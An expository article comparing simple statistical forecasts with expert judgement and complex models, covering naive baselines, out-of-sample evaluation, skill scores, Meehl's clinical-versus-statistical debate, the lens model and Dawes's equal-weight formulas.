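# Simple statistical models against expert and theory-rich forecasts

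## What counts as a simple forecast and how forecasts are compared

A simple forecast is a prediction based on very little, such as the last observed value, a long-run average, or a few scores added with equal weights. Psychologists, economists, meteorologists and business forecasters have tested such predictions against experts and elaborate models for decades, and the simple ones have done better than most people would guess. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used survey data on American children from birth to age nine to train up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes at age fifteen. The typical gain over a one-variable formula was 0.01, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody and 1 is a perfect prediction.

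The claim that "simple beats complex" covers several different comparisons, and a win in one is weak evidence about the others.

### Three contests

One kind of comparison gives a formula and a person the same information. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes a typical case. Eighty students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of ninety first-year graduate students from ten facts about each, such as test scores and college grades. A regression, a procedure that picks the weights that best fit known outcomes, predicted the grades from the same ten facts. The students' predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades on average, and the regression's correlated 0.57 on cases it had not been fitted to. The psychologist Paul Meehl had found the same pattern in about twenty studies by 1954. As Dawes points out, these studies leave out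 whatever only a person in the room could pick up, such as a feeling of liking for a patient. They show only who combines a given set of facts better.

Another kind of comparison leaves out human judges and tests fixed weights against fitted weights. The fixed-weight method puts the ten facts on a common scale, reverses any that go with lower grades, and adds them up. In the Illinois data this sum correlated 0.60 with the grades, a little better than the regression's 0.57. Anyone who counts both results as wins for simplicity is treating the same regression as the simple method when it beats the students and as the complicated one when it loses to the sum.

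Another comparison is between extrapolation and a causal model. Extrapolation continues a series from its own past, while a causal model forecasts it from whatever is supposed to drive it, such as interest rates and spending in the case of unemployment. Clements and Hendry (2008), in *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World*, argue that once the future stops resembling the data behind the model, nobody can prove that knowing the causes helps, and even causally irrelevant variables may forecast better. Suppose unemployment has averaged 5 percent for thirty years, and then a large industry closes and raises it to 8 percent for good, a lasting shift that economists call a structural break. A model fitted to the old average keeps predicting a return to it and keeps missing. A forecaster who repeats the last value misses once and is then about right. Clements's *On winning forecasting competitions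 in economics* treats such breaks as a main source of systematic forecast failure. Forecasts of AI mostly involve the same comparison, between extrapolating measured trends and arguing from causes.

### Few numbers is not the same as no theory

"Simple" here means that the forecaster estimates few numbers from the data, or none. It doesn't mean that the forecast is free of theory.

An equal-weight sum has no fitted weights, but someone must still decide whether each variable raises or lowers the forecast, and choosing the variables takes expertise. *The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) illustrates this with Dawes's formula for marital happiness, in which a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they fight. A formula based on monthly rainfall in Nigeria would have been just as simple but useless.

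A theory can also lead to a simple forecast. Engel and West (2004), in *Exchange Rates and Fundamentals*, start from a standard theory in which an asset's price today is the discounted sum of everything people expect to affect it later. They add two conditions: shocks to those underlying factors never fade, and people value the future almost as much as the present. Today's price then already reflects almost everything foreseeable about next month, and it changes mostly in response to unpredictable news. The best forecast of next month's price is therefore very close to today's price, which is the same forecast someone would make without knowing the theory. Engel, Mark and West conclude that the standard exchange-rate models would have little power to beat a no-change forecast even if they were true. A tie with the no-change forecast is therefore poor evidence against this kind of theory.

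The reverse combination is common too. Many machine-learning models estimate thousands of numbers and contain no account of what causes anything.

### The naive forecasts

A naive forecast uses no theory and estimates almost nothing. Four of them do most of the work in forecasting research:

- **Last value.** Next year will be like this year. Forecasters also call this the random walk forecast, the no-change forecast or persistence.
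- **Last value plus drift.** Next year will be this year plus the average past change. With T observations, the forecast for h periods ahead is the last value plus h × (last value − first value) / (T − 1), which amounts to drawing a line through the first and last points and extending it.
- **Historical mean.** Next year will be the average of every year so far.
- **Same season last year.** Next July will be like last July. Anything with a yearly cycle, such as toy sales or electricity use, needs this version.

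Nau's *Notes on forecasting with moving averages* describes the historical mean and the last value as two extremes. The mean weights every past observation equally, while the last value uses only the most recent one. The mean does better for a quantity that keeps returning to a normal level, like July rainfall in one town, and the last value does better for one that wanders away and doesn't return.

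A random walk is a series in which each value equals the one before plus a random shock with an average of zero. Because the shocks are unpredictable, no method can reliably beat a forecast that repeats the last value. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) explain in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that any method that does better on such a series does so by luck. Share prices and wind speeds are close to random walks.

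They also warn against judging forecasts by eye. A last-value forecast that is updated every day looks very accurate on a plot, because it is the real series shifted one day to the right. Viewers notice the small horizontal gap between the two lines, but the forecast error is the vertical gap. A last-value forecast made once for a whole year is a flat line, which looks absurd even though it is the best possible forecast if the series is a random walk.

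### A worked example

Suppose a museum counts 10, 14, 16 and 16 thousand visitors in its first four years. At the end of year 4, the director wants forecasts for years 5 and 6. The actual figures turn out to be 17 and 18 thousand.

The last-value forecast is 16 for both years, so it misses by 1 and then by 2. Such misses are usually summarized by the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. Here the squared errors are 1 and 4, their average is 2.5, and the RMSE is 1.58 thousand visitors. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

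The standard way to fit a straight trend line is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. Fitted to the first four years, the line rises by 2 a year through 11, 13, 15 and 17, and is within 1 of each actual value. It forecasts 19 and 21 for the next two years. The errors are 2 and 3, their squares average 6.5, and the RMSE is 2.55.

The error ratio is the model's RMSE divided by that of the naive forecast, here 2.55 / 1.58, or 1.61. A ratio above 1 means that the model was less accurate than the naive forecast. Because the ratio has no units, it can be compared across series measured in different units, such as museum visitors and exchange rates.

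| Forecast made after year 4 | Year 5 (actual 17) | Year 6 (actual 18) | RMSE | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last value | 16 | 16 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Last value plus drift | 18 | 20 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Historical mean | 14 | 14 | 3.54 | 2.24 |
| Fitted straight line | 19 | 21 | 2.55 | 1.61 |
| Curve through all four points | 14 | 10 | 6.04 | 3.82 |

The curve with a squared term, in the bottom row, happens to fit all four past values exactly. Growth in those values was slowing by 2 a year, and the curve continues that slowdown until it predicts a decline for the museum. Its forecast is by far the worst in the table.

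### Why a good fit to the past proves little

A model's in-sample fit is how closely it matches the data used to fit it. Adding another adjustable number to a least-squares formula never worsens that fit, because the procedure can set the new number to zero. Past some point, the extra numbers only fit chance patterns in the data. According to *Operational Research* (2023), a review of that field's methods, the main rule of forecast evaluation is to test a method out of sample, meaning on data that were not used to fit it.

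Gogas (2026), in *4Cast Lab*, uses simulated economic data to show that a model's accuracy on the months it learned from can be a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, learned to predict next month's unemployment rate from 229 months of other economic series. On those same months, its error was 0.43 times that of the random walk. On the 58 months held back for testing, the ratio was 1.23. The difference from the random walk in the test months is not quite statistically significant, so the model failed to beat the random walk but was not clearly worse.

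A model that describes the past correctly, without overfitting, can still fail because the world has changed. Clements and Hendry (1998), in *Forecasting economic processes*, warn that in-sample fit may then be a poor guide to forecast performance. More data from before the change does not help much.

A single out-of-sample test can also mislead. If the museum had drawn 20 thousand visitors in both of the last two years, the straight line would have had an RMSE of 1 against 4 for the last value, a ratio of 0.25. Two test values are too few to show which method is better. The usual remedy is to roll the forecast date forward, which means making a forecast, waiting for the result, adding it to the data and forecasting again. At the end of year 5, the last-value forecast for year 6 becomes 17, and the refitted line gives 19.4. On these one-year-ahead forecasts the ratio is 1.73, so the last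 value is still more accurate.

With a longer record, the procedure produces many forecasts. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) applies it to 38 houses, forecasting the next 30 days from each of 48 dates a week apart, which gives 54,720 daily forecasts per method. A single forecast date might fall just before a holiday or a heatwave and favour whichever method suited those conditions. *The cost of ensembling* (2025) notes that moving the date shows how a method handles changes in season, level and trend. Researchers either let the training data grow as the date moves or drop the oldest observations to keep its length constant, which helps when old data no longer reflects current conditions.

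Forecast comparisons must keep the data in time order. In most machine learning, it is normal to shuffle the data and hold back a random fifth for testing. With daily electricity use, a model tested this way could train on Tuesday and Thursday and then "forecast" Wednesday. Later data can also leak into training in subtler ways. Hewamalage and colleagues mention smoothing or rescaling the whole series before splitting it, which lets later values influence the earlier ones.

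Running thousands of models on a test and reporting the best score also spoils the test, because that score is partly due to luck. Cantrell and colleagues guarded against this by choosing the best model on one part of the data and scoring it on another.

### Correlations and probabilities

RMSE suits quantities, but psychologists who study selection and diagnosis mostly report validity, the correlation between predictions and outcomes. Validity ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means the predictions have no linear relation to the outcomes. It isn't affected by a constant error, so a judge whose predictions are all a full grade too high can still have a validity of 1. Dawes thinks this is reasonable when the goal is to rank people, as in admissions. Validity would be a bad measure for a museum director who has to decide how many guards to hire.

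For events that either happen or don't, forecasters state a probability, and the common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 percent chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The naive forecast is the base rate, the event's usual frequency, repeated every time. For an event that happens 30 percent of the time, the naive forecast scores 0.21 on average, so a score of 0.20 is only slightly better.

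### Skill

Meteorologists ran into this problem early because some weather is very easy to predict. A forecaster in the Sahara who says "no rain" every morning will be right nearly every day. The forecast verification guide of CAWCR, an Australian weather research centre, therefore separates accuracy, which is closeness to the truth, from skill, which is accuracy relative to an unskilled reference forecast. Murphy (1992), in *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference*, names persistence and climatology as the two usual references. Persistence is the meteorological term for the last-value forecast, and climatology is the historical average for the place and date.

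*Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines a skill score as a forecast's gain over the reference forecast divided by the gain a perfect forecast would have made. A perfect forecast has an RMSE of zero, so skill measured by RMSE is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's RMSE to the reference's.

The choice of reference can determine whether a forecast looks skilful. The same forecasts from the museum's trend line have a skill of −0.61 against persistence and 0.28 against the historical mean. R² is also a kind of skill score, with an average as its reference, and an average is easy to beat when a series barely moves from one month to the next. The unemployment model that Gogas tested had an R² of 0.87 on the test months, while the random walk had 0.92.

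Even a sensible reference forecast can give misleading results, depending on how it is calculated. Hamill and Juras (2006) examine three standard weather measures that can misstate skill, including the skill score based on the Brier score. For example, if an evaluator pools a desert and a rainforest and uses their joint average as climatology, a forecaster gets credit just for knowing that the rainforest is wetter.

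Cantrell and colleagues had the same difficulty with their survey data. Their machine-learning procedure appeared to predict a teenager's height well, with an R² of 0.62 compared with 0.33 for sex, the best single variable. But when they manually added the child's height percentile at age nine to sex, the two-variable formula also reached 0.62.

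## Statistical formulas against expert judgement

The earliest known test of a formula against experts was a study of parole published by the Illinois parole board in 1928. In it, the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which released prisoners would offend again. He used 21 facts that experts considered relevant, such as a man's age, his offence and whether he had held a job before. A man scored one point for each fact in his favour. According to *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025), only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points.

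Prison psychiatrists had sorted the same men into likely violators, unlikely violators and uncertain cases. When they predicted success, one psychiatrist was right 85 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Burgess's rule, which predicted success for anyone with at least ten points, was right 86 percent of the time. For predicted violations, the psychiatrists were right 30 and 51 percent of the time, and the rule 51 percent. Grove and Meehl (1996) give a slightly different account in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They report 3,000 offenders and three psychiatrists, where Recht reports 1,000 and two. They also put the psychiatrists slightly ahead of the rule on successes and far behind on failures. In both accounts, the psychiatrists could leave difficult cases undecided, while the rule produced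 a prediction for every man.

### The question Meehl asked

Burgess's score featured in one of the comparisons that Meehl reviewed in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the 1954 book that set off the modern debate. Meehl asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better on average when both get the same fixed set of facts and there is a short list of possible outcomes, such as whether or not a prisoner will offend again. That question is narrower than the book's reputation suggests, and he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

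He also distinguished the kind of information from the method of combining it. A formula can use an interview or a nurse's impression once somebody has recorded it as a number or a category. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, Wittman used a scale of 30 items to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. The items included whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" or an "oral-erotic" character, and Wittman based their weights on a reading of earlier studies. Across all 343 patients, the scale predicted the correct one of five outcomes about 81 percent of the time, compared with about 45 percent for the hospital's psychiatrists. Psychiatrists already recorded this sort of information in their daily work, but the scale combined it mechanically.

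Some psychologists thought it was a mistake to predict an individual's behavior from group statistics. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. He either will or won't, and someone who knew every cause at work in his life could say which. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied to this kind of objection that if every patient is truly unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is useless too. Hill's argument is stronger, because nobody has the complete knowledge that Allport imagined, and a clinician who relies on experience is already generalizing from past cases, usually only a few.

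### How often the formula wins

The largest count of results comparing formulas with experts comes from a 2000 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, by William Grove and four colleagues. It covers 617 comparisons from 136 studies of health and human behaviour. For each study, they took the median difference between formula and expert, and counted a win only if the gap was large enough to matter in practice, roughly 60 percent correct against 50, or a validity of 0.57 against 0.50. The formula won in 64 studies, the experts won in 8, and the other 64 were ties.

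Later summaries give slightly different numbers. Recht reports that the formula won in 46 percent of studies, the two were about equal in 48 percent, and experts won in just under 6 percent, as would happen if a single study had moved from a win to a tie. He also puts the threshold for a win at about five percentage points, half the gap in Grove and Meehl's own example.

If anything, the experts had an advantage in these comparisons. The Illinois students in Dawes's study had only the data used in the regression, but in most of Grove's studies the experts had all the formula's data and more. No study gave the formula information that the experts lacked. In 1943, for instance, the psychologist Theodore Sarbin had college counsellors predict new students' grades. The counsellors read an eight-page personal record, looked at interest and personality tests, and interviewed each student. The equation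 used only a school record and one aptitude score. It did as well as the counsellors for women and better for men, for whom it explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in grades.

Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field in which experts do better than formulas, but they found none. The eight studies in which experts did better had no obvious feature in common. Professional training made no real difference to how well experts did against the formula, and experience made little or none.

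Grove and Meehl call the literature "almost 100% consistent", which is true only in the sense that experts rarely beat the formula. Nearly half of the studies were ties. Grove and Meehl would count ties as wins for the formula because it usually costs less, which makes sense for a hospital choosing between two procedures. But a tie on accuracy is no evidence that the experts predicted badly.

*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) covered only predictions by mental health practitioners. It drew 92 effect sizes from 67 studies spanning 56 years. In the strictest sample, which supplied 48 of those effects, formulas were 13 percent more accurate than clinicians. According to Recht, 52 percent of the 48 favoured the formula, 38 percent were about even and 10 percent favoured the clinician. The size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction,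 the setting, the formula and the amount of information available. The two meta-analyses draw partly on the same literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be. *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency* (Yu and Kuncel, 2020) reports that a 2013 meta-analysis by Kuncel and colleagues found the same pattern in hiring and university admissions.

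*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) compared diagnostic rules with doctors' judgement and attributed the differences mostly to different thresholds for calling a patient ill. Some of the wins and losses above may therefore have little to do with who reads the evidence better. A doctor who sends more patients for a scan will miss fewer blood clots and raise more false alarms. Whether that is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, which the percentage of correct diagnoses doesn't measure.

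### Why a model of the judge can beat the judge

Experts who know which facts matter can still lose to a simple sum, mainly because they are inconsistent. A tired assessor may weigh leadership heavily in the morning and hardly at all in the afternoon, while a formula gives the same answer for the same facts every time.

Psychologists separate inconsistency from other sources of error with the lens model equation, published by Ledyard Tucker in 1964:

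r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

Each term is a correlation:

- **r_a** is the judge's validity.
- **R_e** measures how well the best linear formula predicts the outcomes from the cues.
- **R_s** measures how well a linear formula predicts the judge's own predictions from the same cues. It is close to 1 for someone who applies the same weights every time.
- **G** is the correlation between the predictions of those two formulas. It is 1 if the judge weights the cues correctly.
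- **C** is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that a linear formula misses.

Suppose a loan officer predicts which firms will repay, and the best formula for this has a validity of 0.60. Her weights are nearly right (G = 0.9), but she applies them unevenly (R_s = 0.7) and has no extra insight (C = 0). Her validity is then 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.38.

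A regression fitted to the loan officer's past predictions, without data on whether any firm repaid, gives a formula for how she usually weighs the cues. Its validity is G × R_e, or 0.54, because it removes the unevenness in her judgements. This crude copy of her therefore predicts much better than she does. She could match it only with insight that the formula doesn't capture, and C would have to reach about 0.28.

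The psychologist Lewis Goldberg wrote the classic paper on this method in 1970. Researchers call the method bootstrapping, a name it shares with an unrelated statistical technique. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. The model of the judge beat the judge in 42 of the tasks and raised validity by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts, and the margin of error for experts includes zero. One of the tasks comes from Goldberg's analysis of 43 bank loan officers, who used five cues to predict which of 60 large corporations would go bankrupt. Replacing the officers with their models raised validity by 0.03.

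Correcting for measurement error and similar flaws raised the average gain to 0.23 in a subset of the tasks. The 0.23 is an estimate of the gain with better measurements than the researchers had, so the uncorrected 0.07 is the better guide to practice.

Statistical models of human judges sometimes do worse than the judges themselves. In one study, clinicians estimated patients' IQs from summaries of the Rorschach inkblot test, and models of those clinicians did worse than the clinicians by 0.17 and 0.14. Models of five students doing the same task did worse than the students by 0.19. Expertise is unlikely to explain the clinicians' advantage, since the students had a similar one. More likely, the cues had to be combined in a way that a weighted sum could not express, and people could do this without much training.

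### Random weights

Yu and Kuncel tested how much consistency alone is worth. They used records of 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as communication and leadership, and then formed an overall judgement. Yu and Kuncel compared that judgement with supervisors' later ratings of the candidates' work.

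The researchers then replaced expert judgment with random weights. They drew seven weights between 0 and 0.5, applied the same seven to every candidate, and computed the validity of the result. They repeated this 10,000 times. In another version, they drew a new set of random weights for each candidate, so no two candidates were judged by the same standard.

| Way of combining the seven ratings | Company A (231 candidates) | Company B, 1980–88 (195) | Company B, 1989–99 (421) |
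|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's overall judgement | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| New random weights for each candidate (average) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Same random weights for all candidates (average) | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Simple sum | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Fitted weights | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

At Company B, all 10,000 sets of consistent random weights beat the experts in both samples, and at Company A, 77 percent did. The experts did better than fresh random weights at Company A, but at Company B the two hardly differed on average.

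Three features of the study qualify this result. The random weights were all positive, so they already reflected the knowledge that good communication and leadership are desirable. Psychologists made the seven ratings, so the formula replaced only the last step of their work. Yu and Kuncel also tested the fitted weights on the same data they had used to fit them, so the bottom row overstates how accurately those weights predict.

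Most important, each company used more than twenty assessors. At Company A, each assessor saw about nine candidates, too few for Yu and Kuncel to measure any one assessor's accuracy. The inconsistency they report therefore combines shifts in individual assessors' standards with steady differences between assessors. Both are bad for an employer, but only the first would show that individual experts are inconsistent.

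Inconsistency also cannot explain every case in which experts lose to a model. In *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026) gave three professional jury consultants the questionnaires that mock jurors had filled in before an invented wrongful-dismissal case. The consultants agreed with each other fairly well, and taking their majority vote should have reduced the effect of any remaining inconsistency. That vote predicted 69 percent of 137 verdicts correctly. A random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees, predicted 82 percent from the same answers. The reported error rates imply that 78 of the 137 jurors gave the same verdict, so guessing that verdict every time would have scored 57 percent. The consultants therefore had some skill, but they seem to have shared some wrong ideas about what the answers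 meant.

The consultants and the random forest had the same questionnaires, but the random forest had also learned from the verdicts of 273 other jurors in the same case. The consultants had to rely on what they remembered from other trials. Much of the literature has this asymmetry, because "the same information" usually means the same facts about the new case, while only the formula gets an orderly record of past outcomes.

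### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the most famous objection. Suppose a table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table's forecast will stay at 90 percent because it has no column for broken legs.

Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice when a case is an exception, but he argued that these judgements can be checked like any other prediction. If a clinician often says "this one is different", we can count how often she was right.

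Suppose a formula gets 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and a clinician reverses its answer in 100 cases. Ten of these are true broken legs, where the formula was wrong. The other 90 are ordinary cases that only looked special, and the formula was right in 72 of them. The reversals fix 28 errors and create 72, so accuracy falls from 80 to 75.6 percent even though the clinician spotted every broken leg. Overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

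Confidence is a weak guide to which expert judgments are accurate. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* found a correlation of only 0.15 between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy. Yu and Kuncel suggest that people see warning signs too often because such signs make good stories, and then neglect duller, more relevant facts. Their assessors did no better than the random weights, even though they may well have had access to candidates' résumés and personal contact with them, which the random weights could not use.

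None of this applies to a real broken leg, which all but settles the outcome. An expert who overrides the formula only for facts that strong will rarely go wrong. The mistake is to override it for weak evidence, such as a limp handshake in an interview.

### Does scoring by averages decide the contest?

Recht has a more basic complaint. He thinks Meehl's comparison was unfair from the start, because anyone who agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy has already conceded that a statistical rule is best.

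His derivation is short. Each person i has some recorded data x and an outcome y, which is 1 or 0. A forecaster makes a prediction p, and a scoring rule S(p, y) grades it. The forecaster's overall result is the average of S over all N people. Under Meehl's rules, people with identical data must get identical predictions, so Recht sorts everybody into groups with the same data. Let n_x be the number of people in group x, and let q_x be the share of them whose outcome was 1. The average score is then

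S_avg = Σ_x (n_x / N) × [q_x × S(p(x), 1) + (1 − q_x) × S(p(x), 0)]

The best prediction for a group depends only on the scoring rule and one statistic, the group's rate q_x, rather than on details about individual members. Under the Brier score, the expected score of a forecast p is q_x(p − 1)² + (1 − q_x)p², which is smallest when p equals q_x.

Suppose ten prisoners have identical records and three of them reoffend. Predicting 30 percent for each gives an average Brier score of 0.21. A psychiatrist who predicts 10 percent for half of them and 50 percent for the other half, based on hunches unrelated to who reoffends, also averages 30 percent, but her expected score is worse, at 0.25. The extra 0.04 is the variance of her predictions, so this kind of inconsistency worsens the score even when the average prediction is correct.

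The algebra is correct, but it doesn't prove Recht's claim that formulas win "almost by definition". It shows only that nobody with the same data can beat the true rates, which real formulas don't have. Burgess's 21 yes-or-no facts allow 2,097,152 different records, and he had at most 3,000 men, so nearly every group in his table would have been empty. He had to use a sum instead, which could have been a bad approximation. A clinician with a good sense of the rates could have come closer to them than his sum did. The studies were needed to find out that this seldom happens.

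The derivation also assumes that the next batch of people will resemble the last, but rates change, and Recht notes that statistical rules often lose accuracy quickly as populations change. Technology companies keep retraining their models for this reason, while some medical risk scores stay the same for decades after they have stopped working well. A clinician might notice the change first, although Meehl would want that impression checked by counting cases.

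Recht's deeper worry is about using formulas to make decisions. A judge or family doctor may care about benefits to the person in front of them that the outcome data don't record, and a rule chosen for its average accuracy will ignore those benefits. This is a good reason to limit the use of formulas in decisions, but it doesn't weaken Meehl's finding about prediction.

### When experts do learn

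Experience helped surprisingly little in Grove's studies, given that practice improves most skills. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein offered an explanation in 2009. According to *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), they argued that expert intuition is trustworthy if the environment is regular enough to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback.

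Weather forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, but parole psychiatrists and hiring assessors mostly lack such feedback. An assessor never finds out how a rejected candidate would have done, and hears late, if at all, how the hired ones did.

Kaufmann and Wittmann's data fit this account. Replacing weather forecasters with models of their own judgements did not improve accuracy in four tasks on temperature and rain, and it lowered accuracy by 0.01 for seven meteorologists forecasting hail. The forecasters evidently either were fairly consistent or had enough extra insight to make up for their inconsistency. But two of the four people in the temperature and rain tasks were students, so years of practice can't be the whole explanation.

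Goldfarb and colleagues suggest that medical diagnosis and financial risk assessment may also meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions, and some parts of medicine surely do. But Grove's 136 studies include both diagnosis and bankruptcy prediction, and the eight in which experts beat the formulas were not concentrated in either. A field can have regular patterns and professional training without its experts having learned those patterns from experience.

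### Using both

Many clinicians say that comparing formulas with judgement is artificial because they use the two together. Grove and Meehl think this avoids the question. If a formula predicts that a prisoner will offend again and the psychiatrist predicts that he won't, the parole board still has to choose between the two predictions.

Yu and Kuncel nevertheless want to keep people involved, partly because applicants and managers tend to find purely mechanical hiring impersonal and unfair. They list several ways to do this. An employer can average several experts' judgments, which cancels out some of the inconsistency but not the errors the experts share. The jury consultants lost even after pooling their votes. An employer can also use a formula to screen out the weakest candidates and leave the final choice to an expert. This limits the damage an erratic judge can do, but the expert then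 has to choose among the candidates who are most alike and therefore hardest to tell apart.

Another option is to include the expert's overall judgement in the formula as one more cue. In the lens model, her rating improves the prediction if she has extra insight (C above zero). If she has none, a formula fitted to enough cases will give her rating almost no weight, so the employer doesn't have to decide beforehand whether her judgement is useful.

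Language models can now be used to copy experts who can explain their standards. Goldfarb and colleagues at the evaluation company Forum AI interviewed experts about how they judge AI-written answers on news topics, turned the interviews into written standards, and had language models apply them. In judging the quality of cited sources, models with these standards agreed with the experts' consensus better than models without them on every measure. This is much like Goldberg's models of judges, with written instructions in place of regression weights. But Goldberg could check his loan officers against actual bankruptcies, whereas this study measured agreement with the experts' opinion, so a model that copied the experts perfectly would also copy any mistakes they agree on.

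## Equal weights against fitted weights

Dawes at first thought that a statistical model of a judge beats the judge because it applies his sound principles without the lapses caused by headaches and boredom. By 1972, he had decided that this explanation was wrong. He had asked a research assistant to replace the weights copied from judges with random ones 10,000 times for each data set, keeping only the sign of each weight. To his great surprise, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges, and equal weights did better still.

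The best-known account of this work is Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). A proper linear model uses fitted weights, such as those from a regression. An improper one gets its weights another way, such as by intuition, by imitating a judge, by drawing them at random or by weighting all cues equally.

Equal weights make sense only for standardized cues. Standardizing a cue means subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely its values spread. Without this step, an admissions test scored from 500 to 800 would far outweigh a grade average that runs from 3 to 4.

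Dawes's table of validities brings together five comparisons that he and Bernard Corrigan had published in 1974:

| Prediction | Judges (average) | Models of judges (average) | Random weights (average) | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Illinois grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
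| Illinois grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Oregon faculty's ratings of their students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of an ellipse, from its size, shape and greyness | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – | 0.97 |

The optimal weights are the ones that fit these particular cases best, so nobody could have known them in advance.

Equal weights beat regression in three of the four rows that report both. But the two rows on Illinois grades use the same ninety students and ten cues, and differ only in the judges. That leaves three separate tests, and equal weights did better in two of them.

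Equal weights clearly lost the other test, telling neurosis from psychosis, with 0.34 against 0.46 for regression. That test had 861 patients and 11 cues, or 78 patients per cue, compared with nine students per cue at Illinois. For the faculty ratings, the regression weights were fitted to half of 111 students using three cues, or about 18 students per cue. Dawes's rule of thumb is that regression may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before it beats equal weights on new data. The table roughly fits that rule, though three tests can't establish it.

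The 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee is the most quoted number in the table and the least reliable. It is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, which includes the 0.48 for equal weights. The data also leave out everyone the committee rejected, the applicants it was most confident about turning down.

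### Why the weights matter so little

Most of the benefit of a formula comes from adding several imperfect cues together. Suppose there are M standardized cues, with an average validity of v and an average correlation of r with each other. Each cue contributes its own correlation with the outcome, so the sum's covariance with the outcome is M × v. The variance of the sum is M, one for each cue, plus r for each of the M(M − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the variance gives

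validity of the sum = M × v / √(M + M(M − 1) × r)

If four cues each have a validity of 0.3 and correlate 0.2 with each other, their sum has a validity of 0.47. That validity would be 0.60 if the cues were uncorrelated and 0.3 if they were identical.

The same formula explains why equal weights must beat the typical set of random weights. We can treat each of the 10,000 random formulas as a cue. Their average amounts to an equal-weight sum, and because their predictions aren't perfectly correlated, that average predicts better than the typical random formula does.

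Changing the weights, on the other hand, has surprisingly little effect on a formula's predictions. Suppose X and Y are uncorrelated standardized cues. The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse. But their covariance is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and each has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so they correlate 4/5, or 0.80. If X and Y correlate 0.5, the two formulas correlate 0.93.

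This limits how much accuracy bad weights can lose. The optimal sum's errors are uncorrelated with all the cues, so the validity of any other weighted sum equals the optimal validity multiplied by that sum's correlation with the optimal one. If X + 2Y is optimal with a validity of 0.50, then 2X + Y still has a validity of 0.40. McClelland (1978) calculates the correlation for equal weights in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*. When one of two uncorrelated cues should have three times the weight of the other, equal weights still correlate 0.89 with the optimal sum, and at five to one they correlate 0.83. Psychologists call this a flat maximum because a graph of accuracy against the weights has a broad, nearly level top.

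Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, uses squared error to measure the loss from a wrong weight. With one standardized cue, the share of the outcome's variance that the formula explains falls by the square of the error in the weight. If the right weight is 0.9 and the forecaster uses 0.8, the formula explains 80 percent of the variance instead of 81.

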